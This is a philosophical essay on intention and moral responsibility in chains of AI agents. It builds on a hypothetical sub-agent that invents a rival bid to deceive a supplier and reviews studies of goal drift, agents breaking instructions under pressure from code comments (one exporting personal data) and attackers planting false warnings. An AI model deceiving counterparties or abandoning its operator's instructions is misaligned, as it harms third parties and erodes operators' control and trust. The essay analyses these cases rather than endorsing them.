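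But it doesn't follow that sampling prevents choice. An engineer can remove the randomness by making the system always pick the most probable token, leaving the rest of the process unchanged. If the sub-agent makes no choice under this setting, sampling is not the reason. If it does make one, it is hard to see why some randomness in the last step would prevent it. We need to explain why the false bid had a probability of 70% rather than 1%, and the explanation may well involve the target price.

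Keshet also argues that there is no choice because statistical correlations, rather than reasons, govern the output. But a process could be both statistical and responsive to reasons. We can test for responsiveness the same way we test for tracking, by changing a reason and seeing whether the probabilities change. This test could not establish that the sub-agent recognises a reason as a reason, which Keshet would also require.

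Sampling causes more trouble for Bratman's kind of intention. If the false bid and the honest reply were both possible until the random draw, the sub-agent had not settled on either. *Intention Collapse* (2026) describes how sampling turns a rich internal state, which exists before the model produces any token, into one sequence of words and discards most of the rest. After the draw, those words become part of the text that the model reads at every later step. A sub-agent that has told the supplier about a rival is therefore likely to keep to the story. An orchestrator that saves its plan to a file also constrains its later steps. These constraints function partly as a commitment would, but much of their effect comes from the written record.

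### A definition based on what would have changed

Ward and colleagues build their definition of intention in three steps, comparing what an agent did with what it would have had reason to do if circumstances had been different. This avoids the question of what words mean to a model.

The first step in defining intention is to say that an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, not watering them would be just as good for her, so she intends their growth.

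The second step allows for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these would have been enough by itself. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would make not giving just as good if they happened even if she didn't give. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, is not in that set.

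The third step accounts for circumstances. For example, a spy may send signals to lead submarines into a minefield, but sometimes a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield by chance. The spy wanted this result but did not intentionally cause it. The definition therefore also requires finding the smallest set of circumstances in which the outcome has to be certain.

Put formally, the definition uses a causal model, a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which others. One variable is the agent's decision, and another is its utility U, a number for how good the result is for the agent. A policy π specifies what the agent does in each circumstance. An agent that follows π intends the outcomes Y in the circumstances W if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

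E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed in W at the values it has under π]

and no smaller Y or W would satisfy this. E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability.

For the packaging case, a simple diagram might be:

message → supplier's belief in a rival bid → price → utility

Another arrow leads from the price to the supplier's loss. Suppose lying cuts the price by 10%, honest bargaining cuts it by 4%, and the sub-agent's utility is the percentage saved. Lying is then worth 10 and honesty 4. If we fix either the price or the supplier's belief in a rival bid at what the lie would have produced, honesty is also worth 10, so the sub-agent intended both. If we fix only the supplier's loss, honesty is still worth 4, so the sub-agent did not intend the loss. Ward and colleagues also prove that an intended outcome must be on a path from the decision to the utility, and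 no arrow leads from the loss to the utility. There would be such an arrow if the vendor had trained the sub-agent to get higher utility from suppliers' losses.

Nobody can look up a sub-agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues add a version of their definition that relies on behaviour. An agent intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome guaranteed whatever it did. To test whether the negotiating sub-agent invented the bid to lower the price, the company could run the same negotiation 100 times as it happened and 100 times with a supplier that had already agreed in writing to the low price. If the false bid appeared 40 times in the first set and twice in the second, the sub-agent probably invented it to lower the price. If it appeared 38 times in the second set, a mistake or a habit picked up from other people's negotiations would be a more likely explanation.

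The two versions of the definition are equivalent only under two strong assumptions: the agent acts optimally under every such change, and it lies only when lying gives it strictly more utility than the alternative. A sub-agent that loses nothing by lying might keep lying after the price was settled, and the test would then miss its intention.

### Tests on real models

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version of the definition on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It steered the user towards the word and kept trying if the user said "apple", but stopped if the user had already said "banana". By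 this definition, GPT-4 intended the user to get help in the first case and to say "banana" in the second.

A third case shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this result implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Telling the negotiating sub-agent that the supplier has already agreed could have similar side effects, such as making it treat the talks as finished. Ward and colleagues also demonstrated the test on only a few conversations, treating each as a single decision, while a negotiation involves many.

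Other researchers combine behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent navigating to a goal on a grid. Its performance varied with the difficulty of the task but held up under changes that left the difficulty the same, as we would expect of an agent with a goal. They note that there is still no established method for attributing goals to such systems.

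### Evidence from inside the models

The philosopher Iwan Williams has compared internal states of language models with human intentions. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*, he names five marks of an intention: it directs action, can concern the distant future, can be abstract, commits the agent to one option, and plays a part in planning.

His first candidate is the function vector, a pattern of activity that represents a task. After seeing the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old", a model will answer "up" with "down". Eric Todd and colleagues extracted the pattern for giving opposites and inserted it while a model was reading the word "common" with no examples, and the model answered "rare". The pattern therefore directs what the model does, but it may be less abstract than this suggests. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) that function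 vectors for the same concept were almost unrelated when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice ones.

Williams's second candidate comes from Anthropic's 2025 research on how Claude writes rhymes. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude activated a representation of "rabbit" before it began the second line. This representation influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which is good evidence of planning. But representations of other rhymes, such as "habit", were also active, and sampling could produce a different ending on another run. Williams therefore considers commitment the weakest of the five marks in current models, and his overall result is mixed. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* (2026) that engineers who want to build AI agents will have to give them capacities for consistency and unity of purpose,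 through design or training.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, tested a model with 32 billion parameters against a definition based on Bratman. They gave it multi-step programming tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and identified 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, whose output represented the next step. Using only this output, they could correctly describe the step about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and over 90% of the time three tokens before the step began. When they moved the representation from a Python program to a C++ program, the model carried out the same operation in C++ in up to 96% of cases. The representation thus came before the action, caused it, and left open how to carry it out.

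It also lasted while the model wrote the code for that step, but apparently because the model kept reading the goal again from the instructions. When the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the instructions, the model switched to the substituted step about 94% of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model has a goal if repeatedly retrieving it is enough, but not if a goal has to be a single state that the agent keeps throughout. (How well a component's goals hold up over longer periods and under pressure is part of the question of stability.)

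Behaviour can show which outcomes an action depends on, but it may not distinguish a settled plan from a simple reaction. Internal evidence can show that a representation came before the action and caused it, but researchers still have to decide whether that representation is an intention, usually by checking whether it does what intentions do, as *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes. To show that the negotiating sub-agent intended to deceive, we would ideally find a representation of the supplier's false belief before the message, remove it and see the false bid disappear. Neither the rhymes nor the programming tasks involved deception. Sen Sharma and colleagues applied their method to a model that gives harmful advice after training on risky financial advice, and obtained a description of drastic advice before the reply began. But they present this as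 an example, and such descriptions did not always match what the model then wrote.

### Where the intention sits in a chain

If a model keeps taking its goal from its instructions, it matters a great deal who wrote them, and in a delegation chain that is often the orchestrator. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) observes that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. That still leaves agents a lot of room. The orchestrator turned the manager's 10% target into a neutral task, "get the lowest price you can from this supplier", and the sub-agent turned that into a plan to make the supplier believe there was a rival.

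The intention to deceive could have entered this chain in different ways. It was passed down if the manager or the vendor asked for a false bid, or hinted at one, and the sub-agent complied. It was formed on the way if everyone above the sub-agent asked only for a low price and the sub-agent arrived at the lie as a means. There was no such intention if the sub-agent took an expired quotation for a current bid. The supplier would receive the same message in all of these cases, but changes to the negotiation would affect it differently:

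| Change | Passed down | Formed on the way | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the request or hint from the instructions | The false bid should disappear | There is nothing to remove | There is nothing to remove |
| Have the supplier agree to the low price beforehand | The false bid may remain, if the sub-agent is just following orders | The false bid should disappear | The false bid may remain |
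| Mark the old quotation as expired | The false bid should remain | The false bid should remain | The false bid should disappear |

An orchestrator could also form the intention itself and pass it on in harmless-sounding words. "Create competitive pressure" might mean asking other firms for quotations or pretending that they had already sent some. We could apply the test by Ward and colleagues to the orchestrator too, by asking whether it would have written this task if the supplier had already believed in a rival bid. That would extend their definition beyond the single decision it covers, because here one agent's decision is the starting point for another's. The orchestrator's own model of the negotiation would also have to include the possibility of a lie, or it could not have intended one.

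Good intentions can also get lost. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that six language models represented the goal of a message's sender, even when it was unstated, but did not reliably act on it. If orchestrators have the same weakness, it could explain how the manager's wish for honest dealing drops out of the task of saving money, even if the orchestrator intended nothing dishonest.

The components can together produce a deception that none of them intended. Suppose a research sub-agent reports an old quotation without its date. The orchestrator lists it among the current offers, and the negotiating sub-agent quotes it to the supplier, who loses $40,000 by relying on it. Each component passed on what it received, so a test of the negotiating sub-agent alone would correctly find no intention to deceive. Unless the whole chain counts as an agent with its own intentions, nobody intended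 to deceive the supplier.

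## Are the AI components stable enough to be held responsible?

Suppose tests show that the negotiating sub-agent invented the bid to lower the price. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, blame would still require guidance control, so the process that produced the message would also have to respond to reasons. Whether it does depends, like tracking, on what the process would do in other circumstances.

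Responsibility therefore needs some stability. If the sub-agent lies when the orchestrator's instructions are curt and tells the truth when they are polite, its honesty doesn't depend on the reasons for being honest. A stable component can still act differently in situations that give it different reasons. For example, a man who bluffs at poker but never to his suppliers is stable, because his reasons differ in the two situations.

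### Weak, moderate and strong responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness into receptivity, which is recognising reasons, and reactivity, which is acting on them. A mechanism is strongly responsive if, whenever there is sufficient reason to act differently, it recognises that reason and the agent acts on it. Blame can't require strong responsiveness, because that would excuse any human who lies while knowing better. It would also excuse the negotiating sub-agent, which invented the bid despite having sufficient reason not to.

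Weak responsiveness requires much less. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, describes it as the capacity to recognise and act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one alternative scenario. A sub-agent would pass this test if it would withdraw the false bid when the penalty for lying was $5,000, but not when it was $6,000 or $50,000. Yet we couldn't make sense of it as weighing penalties.

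Fischer and Ravizza settled on a moderate standard, which *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) summarises as regular receptivity with weak reactivity. The reasons the mechanism recognises must form an understandable pattern and include some moral ones, but the agent needs to act on a sufficient reason in only one possible scenario. A sub-agent would meet this standard if it recognised a threatened lawsuit, a promise of honest dealing and the harm to the supplier as reasons not to lie, recognised that a greater harm is a stronger reason, and would not lie in at least one case where it had such a reason.

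The philosopher Alfred Mele objected that weak reactivity is not enough for responsibility. A man whose fear of open spaces keeps him from his daughter's wedding might still run out of his house if it were on fire, and it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. Similarly, a sub-agent might recognise every reason against lying but stop only if its instructions said that lying would end the task. If Mele is right, we need to know how often a component acts on the reasons it recognises.

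It is also unclear what counts as the same mechanism in an AI component. It could be the model's weights, the weights with a particular set of instructions, or the weights, the instructions and the conversation so far. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, regards the difficulty of identifying an AI system's mechanisms as a serious obstacle to applying such theories. Experiments can at least show what happens when one of these parts changes.

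### When the wording changes

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Another model rewrote the posts while keeping the moral conflict the same, and four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault. Small changes, such as a different irrelevant detail, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts. That is close to the noise, since the models disagreed with themselves in 4–13% of cases when they saw the original post again. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%.

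How the task was arranged mattered even more. The models judged a sample of the cases in three ways: with the explanation before the verdict, with the instructions moved to the system message, and with no instructions. They reached the same verdict all three ways in only 35.7% of cases. In a delegation chain, the orchestrator usually makes these choices. A reviewing sub-agent might judge the same packaging contract differently depending on whether the orchestrator asked for a one-word verdict or an open comment.

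These flips were most common in morally ambiguous cases, especially those where the model had blamed nobody, whereas inventing a bid is not very ambiguous. Newer models may also be steadier. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on at least nine out of ten pairs of paraphrases, though ten pairs are too few for a precise rate.

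Training can also make a model's verdicts more consistent without making them better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model trained to argue about moral questions and reward its own arguments. Reversing the order of the options changed the model's choice in 14.3% of pairs of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% after. But when it was given the same conflict from each side in turn, it agreed with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, barely down from 45.3% before training. Such a model might side with the company when the orchestrator describes the deal and with the supplier when the supplier does.

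All these tests ask for opinions, but a negotiator can consider lying wrong and still lie. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. All 20 had similar preferences among questions and occupational tasks, which suggests that their choices are not arbitrary. But preferring one kind of work to another is very different from responding to a supplier's interests.

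### Over a long task

A sub-agent may also start with the right goal and drift away from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having models manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and then news reports and emails from stakeholders pushed it towards the other goal. All four models drifted to some degree. When the prompt only stated the profit goal, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, on a scale where 1 is the strongest drift. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift significantly in every model.

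*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, these models kept to their goal for all 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Several newer models continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Some of the others apparently identified the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this looks like receptivity without enough reactivity, though the reasons here were investment instructions, not moral reasons.

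This matters for delegation chains, where one agent often continues another's work. If the negotiating sub-agent had taken over from a weaker agent that was already bluffing, its good record in negotiations it started itself would have been poor evidence of what it would do next.

A model's manner can change during a task even if its goal does not. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 long working sessions, mostly in programming. The researchers copied a conversation at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless text of the same length. When they tested 23 models on one representative session, 17 moved at least 0.30 points away from their usual assistant manner on a scale from 0 to 3, for example by naming a favourite language where they would normally say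 they have none. The change often appeared early and did not grow steadily.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured drift inside the models and found little in coding and writing conversations, but much more in conversations about users' emotional problems or the nature of AI. A change of manner is weak evidence about honesty, however. For example, a sub-agent that starts to talk about its favourite programming language is not necessarily more willing to cheat a supplier.

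### Between copies with different instructions

A vendor may run thousands of copies of one model at once, each with different instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of three models with opposite instructions, such as to put speed before security or security before speed. Each copy completed 12 programming tasks, and comments in the code argued for the opposite of its instructions. The study ran each combination ten times.

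The copies of GPT-5 mini that were told to favour speed obeyed at first, but by the ninth task all of them were breaking the instruction in favour of security. Copies told to favour security showed no comparable drift towards speed. So the instructions did not fully determine what the copies did, and under pressure the model's own preference also shaped their behaviour. Preferences differed between models. When comments argued against protecting users' privacy, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes exported personal data without anonymising it, against its instructions.

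An agent that abandons its instructions halfway through a job is unreliable for its operator, but some of this drift may be the agent responding to moral reasons. In another test, agents were instructed to write passwords directly into the code, while comments in the code warned that attackers could extract them. A human programmer who stopped following such an instruction after reading the warning would seem more responsible. But anyone who can edit the code can also write a false warning, and Saebo and colleagues point out that attackers could use this to override legitimate instructions. The test doesn't show whether the agents would have checked that the warning was true.

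### From one version to the next

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared 22 older and newer models on dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, would do some good. For most developers, newer releases kept to the rule more often. The researchers then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly or replaced strangers with family. Most of these changes made models 5–15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. This effect was larger in newer open models, such as those from Meta and DeepSeek, than in older ones, but smaller in newer OpenAI and Anthropic models.

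An update can therefore change both what a model does by default and how much a given reason influences it. This result comes from answers to a questionnaire, and there is much less evidence about how updates affect working sub-agents, but it is enough to cast doubt on track records. If the packaging company had trusted the vendor's sub-agent because of a year of honest negotiations, it might have been relying on the conduct of a model the vendor had since replaced.

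### Do current models respond to reasons at all?

The shifts that Sauter and Schirmer found are also some evidence of responsiveness, because people in their small survey moved in the same direction. Sekatskaya argues that current models already show some reasons-responsiveness. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, aims that often conflict. Someone who asks for an opinion on a mediocre novel wants both encouragement and the truth, and no fixed rule determines how much of each to give. In her view, a model that handles such cases well must be weighing reasons. But she thinks current models still lack a memory to carry their beliefs and intentions from one session to the next.

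Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, starts from the same theory by Fischer and Ravizza but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The paper compares a model trained to earn high scores from human judges to a table that lists "2" as the answer to "1+1", which gives the right output without doing the addition as a calculator would. In Spizzirri's view, the model has become sensitive to what earns the score, which matches what is right only in situations like those in training. To respond to moral reasons, it would need to keep revising its values through contact with people's moral practice, which a model with fixed weights cannot do.

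The comparison doesn't support the last step, because a calculator's workings are fixed too. The calculator differs from the table in that it gets unfamiliar sums right, so we should ask how a model behaves in unfamiliar moral situations. People also learn much of their morality from approval and disapproval, and we don't conclude that they respond only to approval, though whether an agent's history can undermine its responsibility is also disputed. Spizzirri admits that no test can yet tell real responsiveness from a sophisticated imitation. The argument therefore gives us a reason to distrust good behaviour in familiar cases, but it doesn't show that the negotiating sub-agent can't respond to moral reasons.

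Existing tests may also be too easy. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and co-authors (2026, *Nature*) warn that models may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise tests that point out the morally relevant facts to the model. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* claims that the best models probably reason about morality better than the median human. Even if that is true, the negotiating sub-agent had a different task, because it had to notice for itself, in the middle of a price negotiation, that inventing a bid raised a question of honesty.

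Fleig-Goldstein proposes looking for commitment instead. An agent that breaks a commitment to honesty is a candidate for blame, whereas one that never had the commitment is merely incompetent. On this proposal, an agent shows commitment to an aim if, when its own limits change, it switches to a more suitable method and keeps doing as well as it can. We could test this by cutting the sub-agent's time or memory in the middle of a negotiation. A sub-agent committed to honesty might make fewer claims or ask for a pause to check the file, while one without that commitment might invent a figure. However, a sub-agent could show commitment to low prices in the same way, so the company would have to test for the right aim.

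### The run, the model or the role?

The negotiation may have lasted eight minutes. If the supplier discovers the lie three weeks later and wants to blame "the negotiator", that could mean the run that sent the message, the model behind it, or this company's negotiator role.

Sekatskaya favours something close to the run. Drawing on work by Beckmann and Butlin, she argues that the individual instance is the best candidate for a subject, because information, beliefs and intentions carry forward within a conversation. The run also produced the lie, but blaming it achieves very little once it has ended. During the talks, someone could have told the sub-agent that the claim was false and had it send a retraction. Such a correction can work. Ding and colleagues found that a single short exchange restored the usual manner of nearly all the models they tested it on, though their controls suggest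 that almost any interruption might help. An apology from the run could inform the supplier, but the run could not keep a promise to negotiate honestly next time.

The model lasts longer than a single run and has the dispositions that all its copies share. Blaming it would mean condemning its tendency to invent bids, and correcting it would mean retraining. Retraining could prevent more lies than correcting one run, but it would also alter copies that had never lied and were doing different work. An apology is harder to make sense of here. If the vendor starts a new copy and gives it the record of the talks, the copy can write an apology, but it is no more connected to the lie than thousands of other copies are. Once the vendor replaces the model, the version with the bad tendency no longer acts for anyone, and its successor may never have had it.

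The role consists of the instructions, permissions, stored records and checks that the company or the vendor gives to whichever model does the negotiating. It can outlast any model, so replacing the model may leave a fault in the role uncorrected. In the experiment by Menon and colleagues, the newer models inherited GPT-4o-mini's records, and several inherited its drift too. Correcting the role would mean clearing the old bluffs from the records, forbidding invented bids and checking outgoing messages. But a role has no beliefs and cannot recognise reasons, so the people who set it up have to take the blame for its faults. They can apologise and pay the supplier back.

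None of the three combines everything we expect of a wrongdoer. A human negotiator who invented the bid could hear the supplier's complaint, understand it, remember what he did and behave differently afterwards. A sub-agent with a lasting memory and a stable character would come closer, which is why Sekatskaya requires both for full digital agency.

### What the people could foresee

Instability weakens the case for treating the sub-agent as a responsible agent. It also affects how much blame the people around it deserve, because it changes what they could foresee. Suppose the vendor updated the model overnight without telling anyone, and the new version began inventing bids, which the old one never would have done. The manager has a good excuse, since she had no reason to expect the change. The vendor's excuse is weaker if it knew that updates can change how its model negotiates and released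 this one without testing it.

People sometimes argue as if an unpredictable agent makes every harm unforeseeable. But a person can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular event. Suppose the vendor's tests show a false claim in one negotiation out of 200, with no pattern to when it happens. Nobody could have predicted the lie to the packaging supplier. A company that runs 2,000 negotiations a year should nonetheless expect about ten lies, and if it knows the rate and still lets the sub-agent send messages unchecked, deploying it may be reckless. (Negligence law has its own test of what people should have foreseen.)

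How well people can foresee the risk depends on their testing. Anyone who checked GPT-5 mini only on its first task in the experiment by Saebo and colleagues would have seen an obedient agent. That might excuse a small firm that followed the vendor's advice on testing, but it is a poor excuse for the vendor, which could have run all 12 tasks. Published results now show why it should.

A component can also be stable but indifferent to moral reasons. A sub-agent might invent a bid whenever this would lower the price and the supplier is unlikely to find out, however the orchestrator words the task and whichever version is running. It would respond regularly to reasons of advantage but recognise no moral reasons, so it would fail Fischer and Ravizza's standard and be exempt from blame. The vendor could hardly claim surprise, because a few well-chosen tests would have revealed the pattern.

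If a sub-agent were stable and recognised moral reasons, it would be a better candidate for blame when it lied. A manager who had trusted it would also have a better excuse, much as she would if a colleague who had always been honest lied to her. In ordinary negotiations, this sub-agent could look the same as one without these traits. To tell them apart, the company would have to test them in negotiations where lying would get the company a better deal and the supplier would never find out.

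## When do the parts form a single agent?

In the case of the undated quotation, none of the components meant to deceive the supplier. Testing them one at a time cannot settle the case, because if the whole chain were an agent, the false claim might still be the act of an agent that could have known better.

Philosophers have long argued about companies in similar terms. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found very poor safety standards throughout the operating company, but nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. List contrasts this with a freak stampede, where pedestrians happen to converge and some get hurt. The ferry company may be an agent, but the crowd is too loosely connected to be one.

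List also warns against treating a group as an agent just because no individual deserves enough blame for a disaster and the group could take the rest. We need some independent reason to think that a delegation chain is more like the ferry company than like the crowd.

### French's decision structure

Peter French argued that a company can act in its own right because it has an internal decision structure. In Fourie's summary, this consists of an organisational chart and rules for making corporate decisions, which together turn what individuals intend and do into decisions of the company. Suppose three directors raise their hands at a board meeting to vote for buying a warehouse. If the chart puts the board in charge of large purchases and the rules make a majority binding, we can describe the same event as the company deciding to buy the warehouse. The company would not have decided anything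 if the three had raised their hands in a bar, even if they all wanted the warehouse.

An orchestrator's system can have a similar structure. It has roles such as negotiator and reviewer, permissions that limit what each role may do, and approval rules, such as requiring two votes out of three for a contract. A reviewing sub-agent's "yes" counts as a vote only because the approval rule makes it one. Some critics of French objected that companies don't really decide things the way their charts suggest. Employees may get used to going around a rule. Software can enforce the structure more strictly than an office can, for example by denying a sub-agent access to the signing tool so that it cannot sign.

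The comparison is weaker in other respects. A company's organizational chart usually outlasts any one decision, while an orchestrator may create roles for a single task and delete them an hour later. Employees generally know that they work for the company and can ask what a rule is for, whereas a negotiating sub-agent may have no information about the reviewers. French's structure also combines the intentions of a company's members, and whether sub-agents have intentions is disputed. Someone could therefore accept French's account of companies but reject it for a chain of AI components.

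On this account, the two main events in the packaging case also differ. The contract went through a vote and the manager's signature, so there is good reason to call the signing a corporate act. The invented bid went through no procedure. The negotiating sub-agent's job was to talk to the supplier, but that doesn't make everything it wrote a decision of the whole system, just as a salesman's lie is not automatically company policy.

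### A contract that most reviewers reject

List and Philip Pettit's account of group agency explains how a group can reach a judgment that most of its members reject. Suppose the company signs a contract only if the supplier is eligible and the price is fair, and the three reviewing sub-agents disagree:

| Reviewer | Is the supplier eligible? | Is the price fair? | Should the company sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
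| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but majorities accept both conditions for signing and reject the signature that follows from them. The system can't act on all three majority views, so it needs a rule for dropping one. If the reviewers vote directly on whether to sign, they reject it two to one. Under what List calls the premise-based procedure, they vote only on eligibility and fairness, and the system derives the decision from the results. The company then signs, although only A thinks it should.

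The group and its members can disagree even more than this. List uses an example that goes back to Kornhauser and Sager, in which a court of three judges must find a defendant liable for breach of contract if he did the act in question, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. No judge thinks the defendant is liable, but a majority accepts each premise, so the court finds him liable under the premise-based procedure. If the packaging company added a third condition, such as workable delivery dates, its system could likewise recommend a contract that every reviewer would reject.

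The recommendation still depends on the reviewers. B opposed signing, but the contract could not have passed without B's vote on eligibility. The recommendation depends just as much on the procedure, since the same judgments lead to a signature under one procedure and a refusal under the other. List quotes the philosopher Virginia Held, who argued that a description of an organised group must include its method of deciding as well as its members. In the packaging case, the operator or the orchestrator, not the reviewers, chose that method.

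To be an agent, a group needs beliefs and goals that it acts on. A vote alone isn't enough, because then a few lines of code that count votes would be a group agent. The reviewers' finding that the supplier is eligible is only an output if the system starts from scratch with every purchase. It could serve as a belief of the system if the system relied on it in later purchases, even while C continued to disagree.

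Cooperation isn't enough to form a single agent either. Two people who carry a sofa downstairs share a plan, but List sees no need for a third agent made up of both. *Five elements of group agency* (2023), which is about groups of people, requires a group to pursue its goals flexibly, and its members to accept the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a "constructed voice". This lets the group make and honour commitments. An orchestrator could be the spokesperson, and a premise-based vote could be the constructed voice. But it is doubtful that an AI system could honour a commitment to the supplier if its operator can delete its memory the next day.

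### Do acts originate only in members?

Manuel Velasquez made what Fourie considers the strongest sustained objection to corporate agency. He argued in 1983 that a company's acts always originate in its members, who form the plans and carry them out with their own bodies. The company may shape those plans, but it has none of its own. In later work, he distinguished the intrinsic intentionality of people, who have conscious minds, from the "as-if" intentionality of groups. We may say a company wants to grow because it behaves somewhat like a person who wants something, or because the law treats it that way, but on his view only the people in it literally want anything.

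*Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (published online in 2015), also by Velasquez, argues that a core argument for corporate agency rests on a mistake related to the fallacy of division, the assumption that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. Four people can lift a piano that none of them could lift alone, but we don't conclude that a fifth person lifted it. Similarly, no single reviewer produced the recommendation to sign, but that doesn't show that anything besides the three reviewers and a counting rule produced it.

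List replies that a person's actions depend on her visual cortex, cerebellum and muscles, but none of these is the agent. He adds that even if another agent took over the work of her cerebellum, the whole person would still be the one acting. This second case suits a delegation chain well, because the parts of a chain may be agents themselves. However, the comparison assumes that the whole is an agent, which nobody doubts in the case of a person. For companies, List relies on a separate argument that we can't explain what they do without ascribing goals to them. A defender of group agency in AI systems would need a similar argument.

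The vote suggests how such an argument might go. The system would have recommended signing whichever two reviewers had accepted each condition. The group's overall judgment therefore explains the recommendation better than who accepted what. List holds more generally that a state of the group itself can make the difference to what the group does. Velasquez could accept this explanation and still call the group's judgment "as-if", since he requires a conscious mind. A functionalist who thinks that a sub-agent can have goals has no obvious reason to deny them to a well-organised group of sub-agents, while someone who requires consciousness will probably deny them to both.

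If a company doesn't act, as Velasquez holds, people in it still do, so the blame goes to them. But in the delegation chain, the manager never planned to invent a bid, and we have no good evidence that the negotiating sub-agent has a conscious mind, so on his view the invented bid may not have originated in anyone. His view therefore can't be relied on to assign blame to people when a group's members are AI components, although this doesn't refute it, since some harms may have no responsible agent.

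### Predicting the group as one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. They don't consider what goes on inside the group's members, and they don't claim that their test covers everything philosophers mean by agency. The test is close to Dennett's, but it gives an exact standard for a successful prediction.

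They start with a detailed causal model of the group, which contains the members' decisions, the things those decisions affect, and what each member is trying to achieve. The model also represents the rule behind each variable, so that one member's strategy can change in response to another's. They then look for a simpler model in which one agent takes the place of several. One translation, τ, converts outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and another, ω, does the same for interventions, which are changes that we make to the rules. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

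P(τ(V)) in the detailed model after y = P(V\*) in the simple model after ω(y)

Here V stands for the detailed variables, V\* for the simple ones, and P for the probabilities of their values. The condition is that we get the same prediction whether we make a change and then simplify, or simplify and then make the corresponding change. A model of the purchasing system as a single cost-cutter must therefore fit past purchases and also correctly predict what the system would do if, say, suppliers started to offer discounts for early payment.

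Anything can count as an agent if we choose its goal cleverly enough. A stone, for example, perfectly maximises a utility that is the same whatever happens. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if some change in circumstances would change its strategy.

The main example is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward the action will bring. The actor optimizes only for a high prediction and the critic only for accuracy, so neither optimizes for the reward itself.

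Suppose the actor can send a supplier either an honest message, which leads to a price cut 20% of the time, or a bluff, which leads to one 70% of the time. The pair has a 90% chance of a reward after a price cut and a 10% chance otherwise. The chance of a reward is then:

- honest message: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- bluff: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

An accurate critic predicts these numbers, so the actor bluffs. If we swap the chances of reward, to 10% after a price cut and 90% without one, the numbers become 0.74 for honesty and 0.34 for the bluff. The critic changes its predictions and the actor stops bluffing. A single agent seeking the reward would also have bluffed in the first case and been honest in the second. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this one-agent model is valid for a simple actor-critic system with two actions, if the critic predicts as well as possible and the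 actor always picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

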